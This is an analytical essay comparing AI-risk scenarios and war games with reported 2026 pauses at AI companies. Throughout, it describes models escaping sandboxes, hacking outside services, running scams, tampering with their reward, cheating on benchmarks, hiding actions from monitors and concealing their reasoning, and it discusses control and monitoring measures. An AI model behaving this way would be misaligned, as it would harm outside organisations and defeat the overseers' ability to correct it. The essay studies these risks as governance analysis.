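The warnings in Diplomacy get very different responses, and the strength of the evidence doesn't explain the difference. In 2026, the most safety-conscious American developer publishes research showing that one of its models had become power-seeking and had nearly copied itself to an outside server. Experts are alarmed, but politicians hardly notice. A year later, copies of another company's model escape and make about $140,000, mostly through scams. Nobody dies and the company quickly contains the damage, but within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. The President asks companies to stop releasing new models until people understand what happened.

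Voters can easily picture the scam but not the research. If real politics works like this, a developer that finds good evidence of misalignment should worry about explaining it as well as confirming it.

The scam also leads to a real redirection. At a summit in early 2028, countries agree to pool money for alignment research, and the European Commission pledges 35% of the computing power in its new publicly backed datacenters to safety and security, a larger share than the 20% in Veld's scenario. But Europe is well behind the leading companies, so it has less to lose by slowing capability work. American and Chinese companies, which have the best models, go back to capability work after the summit, though they invest more in alignment.

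A year later, EthosAI, a safety-conscious company, announces that it can no longer meet its safety framework. Its classifiers detect 95% of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. If attempts were independent and every undetected one worked, someone who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. EthosAI asks both governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including models that companies use only internally, because people could lose control of a system while it is still in training.

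This is the closest any of these scenarios comes to a rule adopted in advance that forces the decision. It only partly works, because the two presidents ban the public release of more capable models but let companies keep building them. They limit the ban to releases because outsiders can easily see whether a company has released a model but can't yet see what it trains in private. The danger that EthosAI raised about training therefore remains.

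Diplomacy then splits into two endings after the same agreement. In one, a company finds a way to detect deception in October 2029, researchers solve scheming six months later, and a treaty sets up licenses for advanced AI. The signatories review the limit on capabilities every year and can raise it only by a supermajority. This redirection continues after the first technical success because the treaty covers what happens afterward.

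In the other ending, alignment research goes badly. The release ban makes this worse because foreign safety institutes and universities can't study the models they are trying to help align. In 2031, the American president allows a one-year trial of powerful research systems for government projects, and China does the same within days. Both governments call the trials confidence-building, but their generals treat them as a race. A pause that gives researchers time without access to the models may use up political support without producing much alignment research.

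### What the two races add

Arms Race depicts almost the institution Aschenbrenner wants. The President brings the three leading American companies together in secure, government-owned datacenters. China quickly finds out, forms its own national consortium, and then steals several models before the American datacenters are ready. China has caught up by June 2027, and both governments sideline safety.

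In July 2028, China offers a pause in military AI, and the American government refuses because it couldn't check whether China was complying. The two sides reach a truce in only one ending, after a nuclear standoff. That truce stops some military programs but moves no AI labor to alignment, since misalignment wasn't the reason either side stopped.

In Take-off, EthosAI, the leading company's nearest American competitor, asks the government to slow capability research, but the government ignores it. EthosAI stands to gain if its rival slows down, which makes the warning easy to dismiss even if it is sincere. Researchers at the leading company who ask awkward questions get poor performance reviews or delayed security clearances.

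Later, terrorists use a freely available model to help make and release a virus. Quick action prevents an outbreak, and governments respond with better disease surveillance and laboratory controls. These measures are sensible against bioweapons but do nothing about misalignment.

Both endings of Take-off follow the same decision to race, but the model's goals differ. In one, AI systems mostly look after people, and in the other they were only pretending to be aligned. AI 2027 instead keeps the model's goals the same and changes the vote. A committee deciding whether to slow down would have to consider both what each choice would lead to and how likely the model is to be misaligned.

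In the bad ending of Take-off, misaligned systems agree to build a successor together and take six weeks to work out how to align it to themselves. This closely resembles AI 2027's race ending. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because the Centre for Future Generations gathered informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including AI 2027, while developing its own. It is therefore only weak evidence that this outcome is likely.

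### Which conditions do the authors argue for?

Four conditions recur in scenarios where people redirect AI labor at the leading companies to alignment: the public becomes alarmed, someone outside the company can overrule it, something keeps rivals from taking the lead, and alignment turns out to be solvable in the time available. The scenarios generally give careful arguments about companies and chips, but they mostly assume what leaders will want and how hard alignment is.

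The arguments for an outside decider include Kokotajlo's account of OpenBrain's committee as a bargain between the White House and the chief executive. In Veld's scenario, the President has a second company to rely on, but the government must also be competent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post named this competence and Agent-4's resistance as the two assumptions the scenario explores.

The authors also argue in detail about holding back rivals, though their numbers have changed. *AI 2027* estimates that if countries turned off their AI chips, a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power could do research roughly 5% as fast. Kokotajlo's later rule of thumb for computing power gives a much higher figure:

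$$0.05^{0.48} \approx 0.24.$$

The hidden cluster would then work about a quarter as fast as before, so inspectors would have to find far more of the chips to make an agreement safe.

The public alarm is mostly an assumption. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, but the slowdown ending requires someone to catch it and someone else to leak the memo. Özcan and colleagues assume the escaped model runs a scam big enough to frighten voters but small enough to stop.

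Plan A depends even more on what leaders want. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. America and China might both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the military and who gets the gains. Friedman thinks Plan A avoids this bargaining by giving China much of what it would want.

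He is right that this doesn't show that an American president would agree. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could reply that they are recommending a deal, and that a willing president would still need to know how to make one work. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* lists seven ways the plan could run into trouble, including the treaty falling through and verification taking longer to develop than expected. They still think Plan A would be the best response if verification were slow, but that preference doesn't make the agreement more likely.

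The scenarios also assume that people can tell which work counts as alignment. Veld can write that Elaris devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control, but a regulator would have to check the figure. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways but also a better product. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of Redwood Research want to restrict the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, and they are still asking how to define "capabilities activities". Without a good definition, a company could meet its target mostly by relabeling work it was going to do anyway.

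The largest assumption is about whether alignment can be solved in time. Kokotajlo and his co-authors found the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* harder to write than the race ending because, as a note in the scenario explains, they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They had to assume some technical luck to get there. In *Diplomacy*, Özcan and colleagues let the research succeed in one ending and fail in the other under the same agreement, which is probably more honest, since nobody knows whether it would succeed.

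## Have real decisions in 2026 followed the scenarios?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, partly because their models had broken into other organizations' computers. These are the closest real decisions to the one in the scenarios, but they aren't very close, because people still direct the research and the pauses lasted weeks rather than months or years. The companies also seem to have spent the pauses mainly on containing their models, which resembles the control work in Plan A, rather than on redirecting AI labor to alignment.

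Each company made its own decisions:

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | For how long | Where the effort went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring | Security and checks on training were falling behind | Most new product features, and changes to training tasks | A month for the training tasks, until early summer for most staff | Security, privacy and repairing the training tasks |
| OpenAI, July | AI agents attacked outside services | Some training of the latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Isolation and monitoring |
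| Anthropic, summer | Models got into real systems during tests | Higher-risk training and some security tests | Several weeks for most of the training | Isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | A new model, Astra, looked dangerously good at hacking | Astra work outside the most secure environments | Until each job met the new rules | Largely other models |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of the strongest models | 11 days | AI agents looking for security flaws |
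| OpenAI, autumn | GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in internal tests | Its public release | Apparently still held back on November 18 | Not disclosed |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. The pause lasted two weeks and had apparently ended by August 18, when OpenAI announced it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

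OpenAI made the August decision under a rule it already had. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities and requires strong safeguards for any model that reaches it, even during development. On August 7, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level for hacking, so it restricted work on the model. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published 25 days later, concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

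In AI 2027, Veld's scenario and Plan A, no slowdown results from a rule adopted in advance, but OpenAI slowed down under such a rule before it was sure that the rule applied. The rule is based on a model's capabilities, not its honesty, so a similar rule at OpenBrain could have restricted Agent-4 in September without anyone having to prove that it was scheming. But OpenAI wrote the rule, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient, so a company in more of a hurry could get through the same process faster.

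The September pause began when an agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its strongest models, then resumed both 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the pause in late September but did not disclose until October 23 that training had resumed.

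During that pause, OpenAI used a lot of AI labor to find security flaws rather than to work on alignment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that a "vast amount" of computing power went to agents that searched the training environments for weaknesses. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its strongest models with no internet access.

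It is good that OpenAI found these flaws before another model used them. But they remained even after the company had spent weeks improving its containment after July, which shows how poor the earlier containment was. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

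GPT-6.1 Astra is the case most like Agent-4, because the problem was the model's behavior. In internal tests, it didn't reliably stay within the limits people had set, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time. OpenAI has since introduced other models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber, which appear in its list of safety posts for October and November.

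Shelving a release protects customers and gives up revenue, but the developer may still use the model for its own research, which is how Agent-4 becomes dangerous. However, OpenAI says a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

### Anthropic moved staff before it paused training

In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the company's summer pauses, but it began earlier and does not appear to have been a response to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's latest model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster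 than its defenses. Some researchers also temporarily left capability work to help with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The move redirected many staff, but mostly toward security. That work would do little to make a model honest, though Aschenbrenner would probably approve of the move, since he wants companies to accept slower research in exchange for protecting their models.

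A second decision in April was much closer to alignment work. Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and some tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete without it. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In response, it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system and had every repaired task recertified. It flagged problems in over 10% of the tasks.

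Kokotajlo gives almost exactly this repair as a reason for wanting more time in Plan A. Anthropic did much of it in a month, without an agreement with anyone. It could do so partly because it only had to stop changes to the tasks, not all training.

Anthropic later tested what happens without such repairs by training a model on 80 real tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave as much. This is fairly good evidence that bad training tasks can cause serious misalignment, though Anthropic doesn't claim they are the only cause.

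The repairs were also imperfect. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, after someone left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models. It also paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks while it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. Most of that training had resumed by August 31, when the company described these events.

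### Where did the computing power go?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains unusually good evidence about what a restriction does inside a company. In the week after August 7, the GPUs (AI chips) allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that the other models had started with about

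$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.592}{0.172} \approx 2.9$$

times as many GPUs as Astra. So Astra had about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The restriction therefore freed about 15% of the GPUs in these workloads, and nearly all of them went to other models. If those GPUs had gone to alignment research, the redirection would have been almost as large as Elaris's 20% in Veld's scenario. OpenAI doesn't say what the other models' runs were for, so some of the GPUs may have gone to alignment research. The company describes researchers finding other uses for computing power they could no longer use on Astra.

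Most of the Astra runs between July 20 and August 6 tested safety and security improvements, so the fall in Astra's share may partly reflect safety work that the new rules cut. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which suggests that the restrictions had interrupted it. The scenarios mostly ignore the fact that locking down a dangerous model can stop the alignment research that might fix it, because researchers need to run the model.

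OpenAI reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. That is far more than the 1% in Kokotajlo and Lifland's example for OpenBrain, though theirs is a share of the company's total computing power. OpenAI's figure covers only monitoring, so it doesn't show how much the company puts into learning to align its models.

The evidence that OpenAI moved more resources to alignment is weaker. A TIME article by Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a shift of resources toward safety. According to the newsletter The Deep View, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told TIME that OpenAI had moved significant computing power and a significant number of researchers to alignment research and monitoring. This may well be true, but there are no figures to check it against.

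OpenAI's history is a reason to want figures. About half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. One said nobody had clearly defined the promise, which could have meant 20% every year for four years, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

### Can AI labor do alignment research yet?

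AI labor is now plentiful enough for the choice of where to direct it to matter. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, or about three-quarters of all hours. Hours overstate what agents contribute, because agents do very little high-level planning and needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

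The best public evidence that such labor can help with alignment is the August study of ten alignment failures by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (An earlier title said "reliably" and left out "well-characterized".) For each failure, five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The process went like this:

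1. Other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Each automated researcher chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test data.
4. The researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers shared the results and tried again.

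For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that scored 80% on one benchmark and 20% on another would get 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would get zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

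The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average.

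This comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the best automated method had the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so its result was partly luck. Chen and colleagues say it isn't a direct comparison. A fairer reading is that the automated researchers are useful because they can try many things cheaply. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the humans earned $150 an hour.

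The study also reproduces a problem from AI 2027 on a small scale. Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some automated researchers built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but they could exclude only the cheating they detected.

They chose failures with public benchmarks partly because an automated researcher is safer when people can measure its success. Agent-3 is fairly honest on tasks like these, and OpenBrain's trouble comes from questions that nobody can check. The study makes it much more plausible that a company could usefully move AI labor to alignment today, at least for known failures. It doesn't show whether a company should trust the same labor to design a successor.

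In their accounts of these pauses, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a figure for the share of its AI labor that works on alignment. OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases, such as designing, building and running experiments, which combine capability and alignment work. Without that share, we cannot tell whether the companies are already gradually redirecting AI labor to alignment.

### Who decided?

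In AI 2027, government officials have votes on an Oversight Committee, and OpenAI has no similar body. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The American government seems to have played a small role in the Astra decision. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

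These arrangements worked in August in that the company slowed down, but they haven't been tested against leaders who don't want to slow down. The strength of the internal checks is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

In February, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safeguards. The earlier policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). When several companies are roughly level, almost none of them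 has a significant lead, so the commitment would rarely apply.

OpenBrain's leaders make the same argument about DeepCent, but here it was written into a policy before any emergency. The argument is reasonable if a pause by one careful company would only hand the lead to a careless one. Still, Anthropic paused some training that summer, even though no promise required it to and it may not have had a lead.

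### Letters, promises and a dialogue

Both companies now say that pausing alone isn't enough. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the field, which it says needs a lawful, effective and verifiable mechanism. In July, some of its leaders and many of its employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the letter as urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development.

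On September 6, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed the letter. He wrote that OpenAI would on its own hold back further scaling as needed, but that broader interventions were required. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards, and hopes voluntary slowdowns become common in the meantime.

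Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on September 12. It proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators. ANI reported that month that Altman had promised to match this commitment and that Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

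The proposal that one company can carry out alone got firm promises, while those that require rivals to slow down together got mostly approval, as the scenarios would predict. Embedded evaluators would still be valuable because they could see an internal warning without waiting for a leak, but someone would need the power to act on what they found.

In the White House accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Its terms make it the closest real counterpart to AI 2027's Oversight Committee, but they give officials no vote on whether a company keeps using a model.

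The United States and China have also agreed to talk. In September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is somewhat better than what happens in AI 2027, where Chinese overtures lead nowhere, but it falls far short of Plan A, which begins with a worldwide halt to new training runs and inspectors in both countries' datacenters. An incident channel might help the two countries reach that point, and it would be useful in a crisis even if they never did.

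### Did the race stop anyone from pausing?

In the scenarios, close rivals generally make a pause very hard. In August, OpenAI paused anyway, while its closest rival, Anthropic, was saying publicly that it didn't need to as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated this as a split between two companies that were both preparing to go public. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing some of its training too.

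Each company's pause therefore gave the other less of an advantage than it appeared to at the time. But outsiders learned about most of these pauses late, and competitors presumably did too. A company that wants others to slow down with it would do better to announce its pause at the start.

In 2026 the companies published long accounts of what went wrong, whereas in AI 2027 a whistleblower has to leak the memo. The companies had less choice than OpenBrain does because their models had attacked other organizations. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. If a model quietly sabotaged alignment research, there would be no outside victim to complain.

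Some details do match AI 2027 closely. Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed some flagged training tasks as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer, much as people at OpenBrain ignore monitoring tools known for false alarms. The evidence about motives is ambiguous too. Anthropic's preliminary view is that its models were reckless in pursuing a narrow task and too willing to keep believing they were in a simulation. It is still investigating how far they knew that the systems were real. There is no sign in its account of a long-term plan like Agent-4's.

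OpenAI's fix also resembles the one that fails in the race ending. After the July incident, OpenAI built tests that tempt a model to attack nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This could mean that Astra is better behaved, or that its training only taught it to pass this kind of test. The trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later is some reason for caution, because the earlier model's good results evidently didn't settle how its successor would behave.

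People can still learn something by reading these models' reasoning. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said this would make the situation much more hopeful than the one in their story. Pachocki thinks this advantage is eroding because models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down, and because their reasoning increasingly mixes with communication that the company has to supervise. If he is right, warnings may be this easy to find for only a limited time.

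The pauses also used up little of the American lead over China, which Kokotajlo put at about six months. OpenAI's two general pauses add up to about 25 days. Even a complete halt for that long would have used less than a seventh of the lead, and OpenAI never halted completely. The progress lost also depends on the progress multiplier, which nobody outside the companies knows. If it were 2, an 11-day halt would forgo 22 days of ordinary algorithmic progress. At OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, the same halt would forgo about a year and a half of progress, a loss no company has yet had to decide whether to accept.

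## How much can scenarios and war games show?

No one has had to decide whether to suspend an AI system that does most of a company's research, so forecasters have no past cases to count. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors relied on their own judgment, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. In a tabletop exercise, or war game, people play the roles of governments, companies and other parties to an imagined crisis.

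The AI 2027 team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team forecast computing power early and used those forecasts almost directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate research, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. They mostly explain the reasoning behind dates the team had already chosen, because changing those dates would have required a lot of rewriting. The later forecasts therefore give the story less independent support than they might seem to.

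### How does a war game run?

The AI Futures Project offers its exercise to outside groups. Players represent the American and Chinese governments, the leading companies, Europe and the AI safety community, and one person plays the AI systems. Steven Adler describes playing that role in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI he played became more capable, including at training even stronger systems. He began by rolling dice. In another of the project's exercises, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones.

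Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a real one's would be, which makes the exercises too easy for the humans. But the exercises may also be too hard in some ways. One participant doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the game, which can effectively take over by persuasion before they are superhuman at it.

The same participant had played two other variants. In one, the American president was competent and very worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, and even Brazil, an economic partner, was afraid to support China's counterproposal against American wishes. In the other variant, China was the competent and worried country, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer an American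 government that didn't fear losing control of AI. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, though the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

Two games are far too few to show that an American president can succeed where a Chinese leader can't. The first variant also assumes the kind of president that Plan A needs, so its good outcome is no evidence that Americans would elect one. But the games suggest a reason why the leading country's attitude might matter more, and people can judge that reason on its merits.

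Someone must also decide what happens when a player tries something unusual. Another player, whose AI Futures exercise took more than six hours, wished the game could respond accurately to creative strategies. Instead, the responses depended on a game master's hurried rulings.

The research organization RAND asks a narrower question in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. They face a single crisis, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response. This format shows less about how a race would end, but the game master also has to invent much less of the future.

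### What happened in 43 games?

Intelligence Rising, a different game, has a much fuller record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

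On each turn:

1. Every team invents up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
2. The facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices at once, sometimes with dice.
3. AI advances toward a final level, "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.
4. Any team that deploys AI at this level rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

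No team delayed deployment at the final level because of safety worries, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Players representing companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it until the very end. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop AI together, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

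The games resemble AI 2027 in some ways but not others:

| | AI 2027 | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | China steals a model from OpenBrain | Theft of models or research secrets is among the most common events |
| Who reaches the most advanced AI | OpenBrain, with its rivals behind | Often several teams, on the last turn |
| Defense Production Act | The President uses it in the slowdown ending | The American team very rarely uses it |
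| Attacks by the side that is behind | China considers war but makes a deal | The runner-up attacks in "quite a few games" |
| Waiting when the AI may be unsafe | Four or six of ten committee members vote to slow down | No team waits at the final level |

Compared with the last row, even the divided committee in AI 2027 looks fairly cautious. But some teams in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games did pause before anyone had reached human-level AI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. The researchers call such caution "perhaps less realistic". If real leaders behaved like the players, it would be much easier to get them to stop before a decisive system exists than to get them not to use a finished one.

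Suppose that 40 of the games offered the choice to wait, and that they were independent. If teams had really waited in 7% of such games, the chance of seeing no delays at all would be

$$0.93^{40} \approx 5\%.$$

The true rate for games like these is therefore probably below about 7%, but that estimate applies only to people playing Intelligence Rising under its rules.

### Would real leaders do the same?

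The game's rules discourage waiting. Teams often reach the final level on the last turn, so a team that waits loses its chance to win, whereas a real company could wait three months and then deploy its model. Players also know that nobody will die if the dice go badly, while a real president would have to face the consequences and could be killed by them.

Other findings partly reflect the designers' assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments are usually slow and reactive, but they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They find that nationalizing a company is harder in America than in China, but facilitators made American teams pass extra checks that represented Congress or the courts. These assumptions are sensible, but a game built on them can't be evidence that they are true.

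The players weren't much like heads of state either. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training for such work. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, though 8 were online.

The players were playing roles, so their refusal to wait may not reflect their own preferences. A player who personally wants to stop may continue because they think a chief executive would. Their choices would then reflect what people interested in AI safety expect from chief executives, which could be too cynical. So even if these players are more cautious than real leaders, as one might expect, their refusal to wait doesn't necessarily mean that real leaders would refuse too.

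Portraying China is harder still. The teams playing China generally took safety at least as seriously as the American teams, but most players were European or American, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues aren't sure that confident portrayals were accurate. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

The record is also less precise than one might expect from 43 games. The facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of them, and describe most patterns with words like "few" and "usually" instead of counts. The same three people designed, ran and interpreted the game. They acknowledge these limits and say the game is mainly for teaching.

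War games can still reveal a weakness in a plan. If players keep cheating on a treaty because nobody can inspect their datacenters, negotiators should worry about inspections, even though the games can't show how often a real government would cheat.

### Has AI 2027 been accurate so far?

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had forecast. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below their forecast of 85%.

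The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged within each category before combining the categories. A simple average of the 15 would have been 75%. (The project also later raised its overall estimate to about 75%, which is a separate figure.)

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff happens during 2027, or 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, the takeoff would happen

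$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51$$

months after publication, which is from about December 2027 to July 2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. When the AI Futures Project made its 65% estimate, it also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

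This is a fairly good record for such a specific forecast, but it is mostly about capabilities, money and chips, where people can extend existing trends. For this reason, *AI 2027* says its forecast is much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards. There is no existing trend to extend for the vote on Agent-4. Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether a frightened president would stop the leading company.

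One 2025 prediction that bears on the decision was wrong. In the scenario, OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors, but the AI Futures Project now estimates that the gap between the top American companies is 0 to 2 months. A company with such a small lead would find it harder to slow down alone, so the slowdown ending is probably less realistic than it seemed in 2025.

The project can't yet grade its predictions about misalignment properly. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observes that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned.

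Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", offers slightly better evidence about decisions. Published in 2021, it predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China. Scott Alexander notes in *Introducing AI 2027* that the restrictions came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as Kokotajlo had predicted, and that an expected rise in AI-generated propaganda never happened. Predicting the export controls was impressive, but restricting a rival's access to technology is a far more ordinary decision for a government than stopping its own leading company in the middle of a race.

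### What does extra detail cost?

A detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A).$$

Here is how quickly the probability can fall for a story like AI 2027. The numbers are made up:

| What the story adds | Chance, given everything above it | Chance of the story so far |
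|---|---|---|
| The leading company's best model is misaligned | 50% | 50% |
| Its staff find warning signs | 60% | 30% |
| Someone leaks them to the press | 50% | 15% |
| Officials gain votes on whether to keep using the model | 40% | 6% |
| The vote is 6 to 4 | 20% | 1.2% |

None of these steps is very surprising, but the chance that all of them happen is about 1%. Details like the leak and the vote make the story easier to picture, which may be why readers don't notice that they also make it less likely.

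Lifland accepts this trade-off. He told Filan that the team tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The team chose what it thought most likely for the important points, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, then filled in details it knew were improbable. He thinks the exact goals the scenario gives its AI systems had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

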